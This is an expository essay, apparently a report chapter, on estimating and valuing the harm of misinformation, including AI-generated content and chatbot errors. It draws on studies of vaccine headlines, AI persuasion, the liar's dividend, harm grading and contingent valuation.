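In 2025 an AI-generated video of a cruise ship dumping sewage drew more than 1.8 million views. Most people who commented on it could tell it was fake, and *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) found no evidence that it had much effect on what viewers believed or did. If harm were measured by exposure alone, the video would rank far above an advertisement that 5,000 people saw for a useless medicine, even if 50 of them bought it. An estimate of harm should also include how much the content changed people's beliefs and whether it changed their behaviour.

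Comparing people who saw a false claim with people who didn't does not establish the claim's effect. Someone who sees many anti-vaccine posts probably distrusted vaccines already, which is partly why she follows the accounts that post them. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning who sees the claim. But an experiment can test only a limited number of items on a limited number of people, and the assessor wants an estimate for thousands of items and a whole country.

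### Multiplying exposure by effect

In a 2024 paper in Science, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated the effect of vaccine stories that Facebook's US users saw in the first three months of 2021. MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) explains that they first showed survey participants headlines from 130 stories and measured how the headlines changed people's intention to get vaccinated against COVID-19. Another group rated the headlines for qualities such as plausibility and political leaning. The quality that reliably predicted a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was bad for people's health. The researchers used this rating to predict the effect of all 13,206 vaccine links that had circulated widely, most of which they had never tested. They then combined each link's predicted effect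 with Facebook's count of the users who had seen it.

CIDRAP's *Study: Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* reports that false claims about the vaccine lowered intentions to get vaccinated by 1.5 percentage points, but that links Facebook's fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation received only 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views. Spread over about 233 million US users, that is roughly 0.04 views each, or a loss of about 0.06 points per user (0.04 × 1.5). The researchers' link-by-link estimate was 0.05. Unflagged links that still suggested the vaccine was harmful did less damage per view, but people viewed them hundreds of millions of times. They lowered intentions by 2.28 points per user, 46 times as much as the flagged links.

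The most-viewed link was a Chicago Tribune story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after getting the vaccine. It had 54.9 million views, more than six times the total for all the flagged links. The article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain, but most people on social media never read past the headline.

An audit of AI content that counts only false statements could likewise miss most of the damage. A chatbot can mislead with true sentences, for example by describing a rare side effect without mentioning how rare it is. The EBU's journalists would have marked that answer as lacking context and would not have counted it in their accuracy figure.

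Still, not all of the 2.28 points are harm from misinformation. The experiment measured whether headlines lowered people's intention to get vaccinated, not whether they left people with a false belief. A careful report of a real side effect could lower intentions too. An assessor who wants to hold someone responsible for misleading content has to separate lowered intentions from false beliefs, perhaps by asking readers how large they think the risk is and comparing their answers with the true figure.

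Applying the survey results to Facebook also requires assumptions. Facebook users may scroll past headlines that survey participants read. Multiplying by views assumes that the tenth alarming headline has as much effect as the first. The data cover only links, not videos uploaded directly. And people who become less willing to get a vaccine may get it anyway. According to MIT Sloan, an exploratory analysis found that as many as 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated if Facebook users had not seen the sceptical content. A loss of 2.28 points among 233 million users equals 5.3 million people, so the estimate implies that a little over half of the lost intentions became missed vaccinations. The 46-fold ratio is more reliable than the 3 million figure, because an error that affects flagged and unflagged links equally cancels out of the ratio.

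The same method could work for a chatbot. Researchers would sample its misleading answers, show them to randomly chosen people, and measure what those people believed and planned to do afterwards. They would predict the effects of the remaining answers from their features, and weight each answer's effect by how often the answer appeared in the developer's logs. The control group should see whatever people would have found without the chatbot, such as a page of search results.

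### What a conversation with AI does to opinions

Most large experiments on chatbots concern political opinions. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 British adults and had each discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models. The researchers told the models which side to argue. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. On average across versions of the test, the AI moved average agreement by 9.4 points, for example from 50 to 59.4, which does not mean that 9.4% of people changed sides.

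Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. An assessor who borrows an effect size from research on articles or advertisements may therefore underestimate a chatbot's effect. A month after the conversations, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims. When told to concentrate on facts and evidence, the models moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. But accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training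 and instructions would move opinion by 15.9 points. Conversations of that kind averaged 22 checkable claims, of which nearly 30% were inaccurate.

Not all of the 15.9 points should be counted as damage from misinformation. When the researchers told a model to use made-up information in one part of the study, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive, so the falsehoods in the other conversations may have been a by-product of making so many claims. Across the different instructions, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. If false claims persuade as well as true ones, the six or seven false claims in the most persuasive kind of conversation would account for about 2 of the 15.9 points. This estimate is rough because the 0.3 comes from comparing styles of argument, not from adding claims one at a time.

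The study probably found larger effects than everyday use would produce. Participants were paid volunteers, and Hackenburg and colleagues say it is unclear whether people would keep up such demanding conversations outside a survey. Ordinary assistants also aren't instructed to win arguments. But someone who asks about an unfamiliar eyelid condition has no opinion to defend, as many people do about tax or immigration, so one false answer could determine what she believes about it. Effect sizes from political persuasion are therefore a poor substitute for tests of how factual answers affect beliefs.

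AI has a persuasive advantage over written messages, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that it also beats expert human persuaders in written conversation. If a campaign could have hired skilled people to make the same false argument, they are the baseline, and the excess harm from using AI is the difference in effect per conversation plus the effect of the extra conversations that AI makes affordable.

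### Trust and news reading

People can lose trust in true information without believing any particular falsehood, simply because they learn how good the fakes are. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 17,199 readers of the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a respected German newspaper. In February and March 2025, the readers took one of two picture quizzes, assigned at random. The first showed three pairs of pictures and asked which ones AI had generated, and readers answered correctly only 28% of the time. The second asked where news photographs came from, and readers got 88% right. So only the first group learned from the quiz how bad they were at spotting fakes.

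That group's concern about disinformation rose by about 0.3 standard deviations, a substantial effect for a short quiz. Trust in the news fell much less, by 0.1 standard deviations in the 2025 summary but 0.05 in slides that Campante and colleagues presented in July 2026. Trust in the Süddeutsche Zeitung fell by 0.019 points on a scale from 0 to 3, or less than 1% of its average score of 2.9. Trust in Instagram and the tabloid Bild, which readers rated below 0.8 on average, fell by about 6%. An assessor who counts only lost trust in reliable sources would find very little harm here.

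Participants' later behaviour suggests the opposite. Over the next three days, the first group visited the newspaper's pages 2.5% more often than the second. This difference faded within weeks, but five months later the first group had cancelled about a third fewer subscriptions. The researchers' explanation is that when fakes make every source less reliable, the least affected source becomes more valuable by comparison, even to readers who trust it a little less than before.

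An assessor would report a loss from the survey alone but a gain from subscriptions alone, worth about €456,000 a year to the newspaper. That gain does not necessarily extend to the public. A reader who keeps paying for a subscription because she no longer trusts free sources bears part of the harm from misinformation, as does the patient who spends half an hour looking for a second opinion.

These readers were also unusual, as about 94% already subscribed, and the extra visits came from heavy readers of the paper. People who follow no newspaper might respond to the same lesson by trusting nothing. The change in attitudes also may not last, since a follow-up survey in February 2026 found no effect on concern or trust. Its different sample of 1,683 people was large enough to detect a rise in concern similar to the original one, but too small to detect a 0.05 fall in trust.

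Politicians can take advantage of the same doubts by dismissing a true report as fake. Researchers call this benefit the "liar's dividend". Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested it in five survey experiments with over 15,000 Americans. They distinguished between politicians who make people unsure what is true and those who rally their core supporters against opponents. Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* reports that when a politician falsely called a report misinformation, opposition to the politician fell by 10 to 12 percentage points, to around a third of respondents. The claim made no significant difference when people learned about the scandal from a video, and it did not reduce trust in the media. The researchers also found that a fact-check can eliminate the politician's gain.

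Multiplying exposure by effect does not suit the liar's dividend, because there is no fake whose views can be counted and no developer whose model produced it. Politicians were denying true stories long before AI could make convincing pictures, so an assessor would have to work out how much better the excuse works now. Brookings mentions later work by the same researchers suggesting that false claims of deepfakes might become more effective as awareness of deepfakes grows. If so, the harm comes from the whole industry's progress, and no single company's share of it is obvious.

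### The dispute over how large the effects are

Many researchers think fears about AI misinformation are exaggerated. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued this in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review in 2023, and Simon and Altay defended it again after the 2024 elections. One of their main arguments is that demand limits how much misinformation people consume. False stories were plentiful and cheap to produce before AI, and people who wanted them could already find more than they had time to read.

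Evidence from DCWeekly.org, a Russian-linked propaganda site, is consistent with this argument. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examined nearly 23,000 articles from before and after the site's operators started using AI. The site doubled its output without becoming less persuasive, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*. This is good evidence that AI makes propaganda easier to produce. But twice as many articles would do twice the harm only if they also got twice as many views. If the same readers spent the same time on the site, they would have more articles to choose from but wouldn't read more of them.

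The sceptics also point out that misinformation reaches fewer people than the public imagines. *Echoes of Doubt* cites a 2022 study by Acerbi, Altay and Mercier on this point, and in the Facebook data, low-credibility websites likewise received only 5.1% of the views of vaccine links. Sharing is also concentrated, and Iyer (2024), in *Reviewing New Science on Social Media, Misinformation, and Partisan Assortment*, describes research on "supersharers", who had an outsized role in spreading fake news on Twitter around the 2020 US election. If their followers mostly agree with them already, a false story can do little to change those followers' beliefs, and an experiment on a cross-section of the public would overstate the story's effect on the people who actually see it.

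Researchers have struggled to find effects of false content on elections. In 2017 Kalla and Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments and found that campaign contact had minimal persuasive effects in general elections. If campaign contact rarely changes votes, a fake video probably won't either. Some researchers argue that alarm is also harmful. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found in 2024 that alarmist talk about disinformation made Americans less satisfied with their democracy and more willing to restrict speech.

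Simple arithmetic supports their worry. Suppose that 5% of the items a person reads are false, so she reads 19 accurate items for every false one. If a warning makes her one percentage point less likely to believe each accurate item, she loses as many true beliefs as the number of false beliefs she would gain if she became 19 points more likely to believe each false item. The same arithmetic is also a reason to take AI misinformation seriously, because a small loss of trust in good sources can matter more than a large rise in gullibility.

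The demand argument applies better to propaganda than to chatbot errors. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash wants an accurate answer but may get false information. The demand for answers, which is very large, determines how many people see these errors. The argument about low exposure also depends on a narrow definition of misinformation, because outright falsehoods were rare in the Facebook data but misleading headlines were not.

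Failing to detect an effect on an election does not show that there was none. To have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point change in a candidate's support, an experiment would need two groups of about 157,000 people, each twice the size of Hackenburg and colleagues' whole sample. A half-point change can decide a close election. An assessor can't claim damages for an effect merely because nobody has ruled it out, but she should report the range of effects consistent with the evidence instead of writing "no effect".

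Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people. In 2016 many thousands of Americans believed the "Pizzagate" story, which accused powerful people of abusing children in the cellar of a Washington restaurant. Most did nothing about it, but one man attacked the restaurant. A survey of average attitudes would have shown almost no effect from the story.

Slow effects are the hardest to establish because an experiment usually lasts minutes, while people may meet similar claims for years. Repetition makes claims seem truer. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues cite evidence of this ranging from a 1945 study of wartime rumours to experiments in 2022, one of which found the effect even for highly implausible statements. Whether small effects add up depends on how quickly they fade. Suppose that each month's false content moves the average person by half a point. The total will never exceed about 0.8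 points (0.5 ÷ 0.6) if 40% of the accumulated shift survives each month, but it will eventually approach 10 points (0.5 ÷ 0.05) if 95% survives.

Hackenburg's one-month figures look more like the first case. But whatever remains after a month may fade much more slowly, and researchers can't tell from a single follow-up. To estimate a slow effect, they need at least two later measurements, ideally many months apart, and some people who encountered the claim repeatedly.

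Natural experiments can cover longer periods. After the Hillsborough stadium disaster of 1989, people in Merseyside boycotted The Sun, a strongly Eurosceptic tabloid, because of its coverage. Foos and Bischof (2021) compared three decades of opinion data from Merseyside and other parts of England, and found that the boycott made attitudes to the European Union more positive. The result shows that years of reading a newspaper can have an effect that researchers can measure when one area stops reading it. It does not measure the effect of misinformation, because much of what The Sun printed about Europe was opinion. AI companies sometimes launch a product in one country months before another, which allows a similar comparison over a shorter time.

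### Grading claims by their risk of harm

When nobody can measure a claim's effect, an assessor can still judge what effect it could have. *Fact-checking what matters* (Cunliffe-Jones, 2026) describes a method for grading this potential, which fact-checkers have tried in Europe, Africa and the Middle East. Peter Cunliffe-Jones, a former journalist who founded the fact-checking organisation Africa Check, developed the method by comparing false claims that had caused harm with similar ones that had not.

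The grader first asks whether the claim would give anyone who believed it a substantially false picture of events. If so, she considers whether enough people believe it to cause the harm in question, which might take one person for a violent attack but thousands for an effective boycott. She then asks whether those people have the means and motive to act, either now or after hearing the claim repeated. Earlier research must also show that similar claims have caused this type of harm. Neither a false belief nor a passing emotion counts as harm by itself. In a few cases the method doesn't require belief, such as when a false headline gets people to click on a link carrying a computer virus.

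Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues used this method in their October 2026 report, a University of Westminster and Full Fact project under the UK AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund. They graded 112 items of suspected AI content that Full Fact had checked between January 2025 and March 2026.

| Grade | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only narrowly inaccurate | 17 | Fake picture of Venezuela's president in US custody, when he really was in custody |
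| Any resulting action would not matter | 19 | A supercar that survived the Los Angeles fires |
| Too few people believed it | 24 | The cruise ship |
| Believers lacked the means or motive to act | 6 | Fake hurricane footage that fooled people far from the storm |
| Potential for specific harm | 46 | Fake news article steering people to a cryptocurrency trading platform |

View counts were a poor guide to potential harm. Of the 112 items, 22 had at least a million views, and more than half of those had little or no potential for harm. A fake video of a Conservative MP announcing his defection to Reform UK had only about 2,000 views, but the false claim came up in Parliament at Prime Minister's Questions.

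These grades describe what could happen, and the researchers say that proving actual effects would take further work. The finding that 41% of items had potential for harm also can't be applied to AI content in general, because Full Fact chooses claims that seem worth checking. Its fact-checkers were certain that AI was involved in only 33 of the 112 cases. Just two items featured text from a chatbot, so the report is of little use for judging what people read in private chats.

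The method is also weakest on diffuse harm. It treats every substantially false claim, 94 of the 112 in this case, as giving the public slightly more reason to distrust information. The grader does not measure how much each claim adds to that distrust, and it counts them all equally. A false answer that leaves a million people very slightly worse informed but prompts none of them to do anything harmful would get the lowest grade for specific harm.

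Graders also have to agree with one another. Reasonable people could differ over how many believers are enough, or whether angry comments show a motive to act. CAMRI's *Trial finds predictive model helps fact-checkers identify false claims* describes a 2024 trial of the method on 100 claims. Researchers from the University of Wisconsin-Madison who studied it found it useful for choosing what to check, but warned that it was hard to apply consistently across people and organisations. For the 2026 report, the team reviewed its own findings against what it calls a gold standard. Even so, the report classes 18 items as only narrowly inaccurate but lists only 17 as harmless for that reason, although the first question should have cleared all 18. One item makes little difference to the total, but its grade could matter a lot to a company whose liability depends on it.

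A stricter test would have two people grade the same items without seeing each other's answers. Simple agreement can be misleading, since two graders who each picked 41% of items at random would agree on about 52% of them. If they agreed on 80%, that would be 28 of the 48 percentage points available above chance, or roughly 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That might be enough for a fact-checker deciding what to look at next, but a regulator setting a penalty should expect closer agreement.

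Graders can agree and still be wrong, because people with the same training can make the same mistake. Cunliffe-Jones wants independent researchers to compare the method's predictions with what happened. Those researchers would also need to track the claims that graders dismissed as harmless. An assessor working on a chatbot can already use the grades to decide which errors to test in experiments, as long as she includes some low-graded ones to find out what the graders missed.

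## Putting a money value on the harm

Courts award damages in money, and regulators compare the cost of a rule with its benefits, so an assessor usually has to express the effects of false answers in dollars. Economists already do this for clean rivers and healthy coastlines, which have no market price either. Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, points out that leaving a loss out of an analysis in effect values it at zero, while forbidding an activity whatever the cost treats the loss as infinite.

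The money value put on a harm depends heavily on the method. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, one group of economists put the direct loss from spoiled recreation at $4 million. Another group surveyed the American public and estimated that people would have paid about $3 billion to avoid a similar spill. The second estimate also included what the coast was worth to people who would never go there. Anyone valuing the harm from misinformation also has to choose which losses to count.

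### Multiplying exposure, effect and cost

A damage function multiplies exposure, effect per exposure and cost per effect to get total harm. The simplest environmental case is a spill that kills fish. Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993), in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, advised the US ocean agency, NOAA, on valuing such damage. They work out a fishing fleet's loss like this:

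*loss = fall in the catch × market price − costs the fleet avoided*

Landing records and fish markets supply most of the numbers, so this part of a claim is relatively easy to settle. For false answers, the equivalent is:

*damage = people who ask × share who get a false answer × change in behaviour × cost per change*

In a hypothetical example, one million people ask chatbots about a vaccine, and 5% of them, or 50,000, get a false answer. Vaccination among those 50,000 falls by 2 percentage points, so 1,000 people who would have had the vaccine go without it. If each missed vaccination costs $300, the damage is $300,000.

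Audits and experiments can supply the first three terms. The $300 has to come from health economics, and it varies widely with the disease. The University of Nebraska Medical Center (2026) reports that US measles outbreaks in 2025 cost $244 million, or about $104,600 per case. If 350 missed vaccinations produce one extra case, each missed vaccination costs about $300. If it takes only 50, because the neighbours are unvaccinated too, each costs about $2,100.

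Most of the cost of the measles outbreaks came from containing them, through measures such as contact tracing and emergency vaccination, and from missed work and school. Much of it therefore fell on health departments, employers and other families. That part is an externality in the strict sense, even when the person who skipped the vaccine had asked the chatbot herself.

### What COVID-19 misinformation cost

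Several groups have applied damage functions to COVID-19 misinformation. None of them isolates AI's contribution, but anyone assessing that contribution would have to make the same assumptions.

The Council of Canadian Academies' *Fault Lines* (2023) estimates that misinformation caused 13,000 hospital admissions, 2,800 deaths and C$299 million in hospital costs in Canada. The estimate depends on how many people would otherwise have been vaccinated by the end of November 2021. ScienceUpFirst's *The cost of misinformation* puts that number at over 2.35 million, all of whom believed that the pandemic was a hoax or less serious than it was. Dividing the hospital costs by this number gives about C$127 per missed vaccination, which makes the invented $300 look reasonable.

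But the C$299 million leaves out doctors' fees, outpatient treatment, long COVID, lost wages and the value of the lives lost. Economists value deaths by looking at what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. This amount is called the "value of a statistical life", and $10 million is broadly in line with what US agencies use. At C$10 million each, the Canadian deaths add C$28 billion, which raises the cost of a missed vaccination from C$127 to about C$12,000.

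The newest American estimate also counts the cost of hospitalizations but not deaths. Higgins, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation about COVID-19 Vaccines Cost the United States $2 Billion from Hospitalizations*, simulated the 2021 epidemic with and without vaccine misinformation. They attributed about 66,000 hospital admissions (range 59,300 to 72,500) to the misinformation. *Cost of Vaccine Misinformation on the US Healthcare System*, a summary of the same model, adds 45,000 avertable deaths. At $10 million each, those deaths come to $450 billion, or 225 times the $2 billion estimate for hospitalizations.

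The simulation used the prevalence of misinformation and of vaccine hesitancy in each state and age group. Its range of about 10% either way looks too narrow to account for the main uncertainty, which is whether false beliefs made people refuse the vaccine or people adopted those beliefs after deciding against it.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the best-known estimate in 2021. EpiMonitor's *Hopkins Center Makes Visible The Harms And Costs Of Bad Information* gives the calculation. Voluntary refusal of the COVID-19 vaccine was costing the United States at least $1 billion a day, and the center assumed that misinformation and disinformation caused between 5% and 30% of that, or $50 million to $300 million a day.

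The 5% to 30% is an attributable fraction, the share of cases of a harm that would not have occurred without a given exposure. Nobody had measured it. Papuc (2021), in *Refuzul vaccinării cauzează prejudicii zilnice de 1 Miliard de dolari*, quotes the Hopkins team's own warning that few studies establish a causal link, and that distrust of the medical system or unease about a new treatment can lead to refusal without any misinformation. The team says that misinformation is "linked" to 5% to 30% of refusals, and the calculation then treats every linked refusal as a caused one. It also assumes that people who refuse because of misinformation cost as much as other refusers, although an older group would cost more. (Papuc's headline puts the top of the range at 300,000 million dollars a day, a thousand times too high, so it is worth checking figures like these against the original.)

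Only about $60 million of the daily $1 billion was financial loss from healthcare costs and lost work. The rest was the value the team placed on deaths and long-term illness. A court that awarded only financial losses would therefore start from $3 million to $18 million a day.

The Hopkins range totals $12 billion to $74 billion from May to December 2021. Valuing the deaths in the model by Higgins and colleagues gives $450 billion for the same country and mostly the same months. Hopkins called its $1 billion a minimum and noted that the costs were much higher during the Delta wave, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, two careful teams can evidently differ by a factor of six or more on a disease with excellent records. An assessor of chatbot errors will have worse data and should report the attributable fraction separately so that readers can substitute their own.

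### What people spend to protect themselves

People who know about pollution often pay to avoid it, and their spending is evidence of what clean air or water is worth to them. When an industrial solvent got into a public well in Perkasie, Pennsylvania, in the late 1980s, economists valued part of the damage by adding up what households spent on bottled water, on filters, and on boiling or fetching water. The general formula is:

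*protective cost = extra purchases + extra time × value of an hour*

"Extra" means in excess of the baseline, since some households buy bottled water anyway.

Protecting oneself from misinformation mainly takes time. Suppose all million people in the vaccine example know that chatbots make mistakes, so each spends three minutes more checking the answer than they would have spent checking a leaflet. At $20 an hour, that time is worth $1 per person, or $1 million in total. This is more than three times the damage from missed vaccinations, and 95% of the loss falls on people whose answers were right.

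An assessor can add the two figures only if the 2-point fall in vaccination came from an experiment in which participants were free to check the answer. If they could not check it, the estimate of 1,000 missed vaccinations includes some that checking would have prevented.

Protective spending can overstate the harm because many purchases also serve other purposes. The German readers who kept their newspaper subscriptions after learning how convincing AI pictures can be were also paying for sport and crosswords. More often, it will understate the harm because it leaves out the harm that gets past the protection and everyone who does not know there is anything to guard against. Households that had not heard about the solvent did not buy bottled water to avoid it, and someone who does not doubt a false answer will not take three minutes to check it.

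### The cost of restoration

An assessor can also price the repairs. Under the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990, Arrow and colleagues explain, the government can recover the cost of restoring a damaged resource, the value the public lost, and the reasonable cost of assessing the damage:

*claim = cost of restoration + value lost until recovery + cost of assessment*

Exxon spent about $2 billion on response and restoration, according to Carson, and paid another $1 billion in damages. The law required the government to spend the damages on restoring the injured resources or acquiring similar ones. Basing damages on the cost of repair is attractive because an engineer can estimate the cost of cleaning a beach without anyone deciding what a seabird is worth. Abatement, the court-ordered remedy that ends a public nuisance or pays to repair its continuing effects, also starts from the cost of repair.

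Restoration could be unusually cheap for chatbot errors, because a developer can use its logs to find the accounts that received a false answer and send them a correction. In the vaccine example, suppose a correction inside the app costs 10 cents a person, or $5,000 for all 50,000, and wins back a quarter of the missed vaccinations, preventing $75,000 of damage. If nurses telephoned the same people instead, at $12 a call, the cost would be $600,000, twice the damage the calls would prevent even if they won back every missed vaccination. The cost of repair is therefore not a measure of harm by itself, and an assessor who uses it needs to show that the repair is worth roughly what it costs.

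Lost trust is much harder to repair, because nobody has a tested procedure for restoring it. A fund could pay for fact-checkers or local newsrooms, much as the government in Alaska acquired similar resources to replace the damaged ones. But nobody could tell whether this had restored trust to its former level without a measurement from before the damage, and for most places and topics no such measurement exists.

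### Asking people what they would pay

The $3 billion for the Exxon Valdez spill came from contingent valuation, a survey method that estimates willingness to pay for something not sold in any market. Willingness to pay is the most a person would give up to obtain a benefit or avoid a harm. The total is simple to calculate:

*total value = average willingness to pay per household × number of households*

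The method exists to measure what economists call passive-use value. A person in Ohio may want the Alaskan coast to stay clean though she will never visit it, and nothing she buys reveals this. A person who never uses a chatbot may likewise want to live among people who are well informed about vaccines. Estimates based on damage functions or protective spending would miss most of that value.

Alaska paid for the Exxon Valdez survey, which Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (2003) later published as *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*. Carson notes that the state shared the results with Exxon and that the company settled for about $3 billion. Only $1 billion of that was damages for harm to natural resources as such, so the settlement matches the survey's estimate less closely than the total suggests. After the settlement, Exxon held a conference to present research it had sponsored while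 preparing for the case, which concluded overall that contingent valuation was unreliable. The government responded by asking the panel led by Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, both Nobel laureates, to examine the method.

The panel set demanding rules. Researchers should interview a random sample of the population, preferably face to face, and ask how people would vote on a specific programme that would cost them a stated amount. They should describe the damage accurately, remind people of substitutes and other ways to spend their money, let them decline to vote, and ask why they voted as they did. When choosing between designs, researchers should pick the one that gives the lower value. For that reason the panel preferred to ask what people would pay to prevent a future spill, although in theory the right measure of past damage is the compensation they would accept, which is usually higher.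 A survey that met these conditions could be "the starting point of a judicial process of damage assessment".

The US government followed much the same approach after the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010. Its economists spent more than three years designing the survey. Interviewers then visited 3,656 adults and described a programme that would prevent a similar spill, paid for by a one-off tax on each household. The economists randomly varied the tax and the list of injuries. The shorter list covered oiled marshes, dead birds and lost recreation trips, and the longer one added injuries to dolphins, deep-water corals, young sea turtles and other animals.

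| One-off tax | Voted yes, shorter list | Voted yes, longer list |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | 52.2% | 57.7% |
| $65 | 43.5% | 48.8% |
| $135 | 35.6% | 38.0% |
| $265 | 28.3% | 34.6% |
| $435 | 24.2% | 28.1% |

These votes give a minimum for the average amount people would pay. With the longer list, 28.1% of people would pay $435, and the calculation assumes they would pay no more than that. Another 6.5% would pay $265 but not $435, so they count as $265. This continues down to the 42.3% who would refuse even $15 and count as $0. The average comes to about $152, close to the published $153. Multiplying the published figure by nearly 113 million households gives $17.2 billion. BP's 2016 settlement included $8.8 billion for damage to natural resources, but the reasoning behind that amount is confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the survey influenced it.

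Researchers could use the same design for a survey about misinformation. They might describe a programme of independent audits that would keep 98% of chatbots' health answers accurate instead of 93%, state the tax that would fund it, and ask respondents to vote for or against it.

### Objections to survey values

Diamond and Hausman (1994), in *Contingent Valuation*, conclude that the method is unfit for assessing damage. Their main complaint is that people give similar answers for goods that should have different values. Suppose someone would pay $5 to prevent false health answers and, once those were prevented, another $4 to prevent false financial ones. She should be willing to pay about $9 to prevent both together. Diamond and Hausman knew of no survey that had passed this kind of test.

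In a survey by Desvousges and colleagues, people would pay as much to save 2,000 migratory birds from oily ponds as to save 20,000 or 200,000, a result that Arrow and colleagues found especially striking. Defenders of the method blamed the wording, since the questionnaire described 2,000 birds as "much less than 1%" of the population and 200,000 as "about 2%", which may have sounded like the same small number. Arrow and colleagues thought the result still raised serious questions, and said they would judge a survey unreliable if its answers varied too little with the size of the damage.

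In the Deepwater Horizon survey, more people voted yes for the longer list of injuries at every tax amount, and average willingness to pay was $153, against $136 for the shorter list. This answers the charge that people ignore the scale of the damage altogether. But any increase would pass this test, so it is weaker than the one Diamond and Hausman wanted. Adding dolphins, corals and turtles to the list raised the average by only $17, with a margin of error of about $18 either way, and economic theory provides no standard for whether $17 is enough.

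People also say they would pay more than they actually do, which is called hypothetical bias. The panel cites an experiment on two Montana rivers in which more people offered to contribute when the contribution was imaginary than when researchers asked for cash, although the amounts were similar among those who contributed. This bias can greatly inflate a total. In the Deepwater Horizon calculation, people who accepted the highest tax account for about $122 of the $152 average. If one person in ten votes yes to any tax because the cause sounds good, those votes alone add $43.50 to the average and $4.9 billion to the total.

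Carson replies that the incentives depend on the question. When people believe that the government may act on the survey, that everyone would then have to pay, and that the offer is take it or leave it, their best strategy is to vote as they would in a binding referendum. He adds that shoppers also behave in ways that simple economic theory does not predict, yet economists still use market prices. His arguments support well-made surveys, but offer little support for a quick online poll about "fake news" that asks people to name a sum.

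Both sides had a stake in the dispute. *Contingent Valuation Surveys* points out that Diamond and Hausman testified to the panel on behalf of oil and chemical companies, and that Carson had worked on the survey for Alaska. The panel took a position between them. It expected surveys to overstate willingness to pay, saw no mechanical way to correct for this, and relied on cautious survey design to offset it.

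Two other problems it describes apply especially to AI. Some respondents vote yes because they dislike big business, and plenty of people dislike technology companies. Respondents may also base their answers on their own idea of the damage instead of the questionnaire's description. Someone who thinks that half of what chatbots say is false will pay a lot to prevent it, even after an interviewer has told her that the figure is 7%. The interview could also add to her alarm, as the picture quiz did for the German newspaper readers.

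One of the panel's suggestions for future research may be its most useful for valuing harm to information. Because surveys are better for comparing things than for pricing them, the panel suggested that the government could agree on values for a few standard oil spills, then ask people whether a new spill was better or worse than each. An assessor could do the same with a few well-documented errors, such as a false diagnosis that sold useless glasses, and ask people to rank new errors against them.

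### Paying for everyone to leave

One social media experiment avoids much of the hypothetical bias by using real money. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) asked more than 1,000 US college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The researchers would later make some of them an offer at random, and a student whose stated price was low enough would get the money and have to deactivate the app. Students could therefore only lose by naming a false price.

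Users wanted an average of $55 to give up TikTok and $47 to give up Instagram if other students stayed on the app. If the deactivation covered all participating students at their university, TikTok users would instead pay an average of $24 for it and Instagram users $6. Students who did not use the apps would pay even more. Users stayed mainly for fear of missing out, so they kept using apps that many wished did not exist.

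Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, express the relationship like this:

*value of using the app while others use it = value of the app's existence − value of being left out*

Compared with a world without TikTok, the average user is $24 worse off using the app and would be $79 worse off if they quit while others stayed. Using it is therefore worth $55 to them. An ordinary estimate of consumer benefit would count only that $55, so the overall effect would look positive when it is negative.

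An assessor could make the same mistake with chatbots by taking a person's subscription as evidence that chatbots have left her better informed than she would have been without them. She may find one worth $20 a month now because searching a web full of AI-written pages has become tiresome, and still prefer the web as it was.

The amounts themselves can't be applied to misinformation, because fear of missing out has little to do with false information, and Arrow and colleagues specifically warn against generalising from college students to all adults. The offer of a mass deactivation was also less certain than the individual one, since it depended on recruiting two-thirds of the students at a university. Participants put the chance of that at roughly 45% for Instagram. Those who thought it more likely placed an even lower value on the app's existence, so the doubt probably made the measured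 value less negative. When the researchers repeated the experiment with map apps, which put little pressure on people who don't use them, students valued the apps' existence positively, so the wording of the questions probably doesn't explain the negative values.

### When people do not want the correction

False information causes a problem for surveys that ask people what they would pay to prevent a harm, because it can change what they believe is true. Pollution economists never had to solve this problem, since oil does not change what people think of oil. Someone who has come to believe an AI's false claim that a vaccine is dangerous will see the claim as a useful warning and say she would have paid nothing to prevent it.

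Suppose that in a survey, 80 out of 100 households say they would pay $6 to prevent a false claim from spreading, and the other 20 believe the claim and would pay nothing. The average is $4.80 per household. If the claim spreads until 60 households believe it, the average falls to $2.40, so the estimated harm halves even though the number of misled households has tripled.

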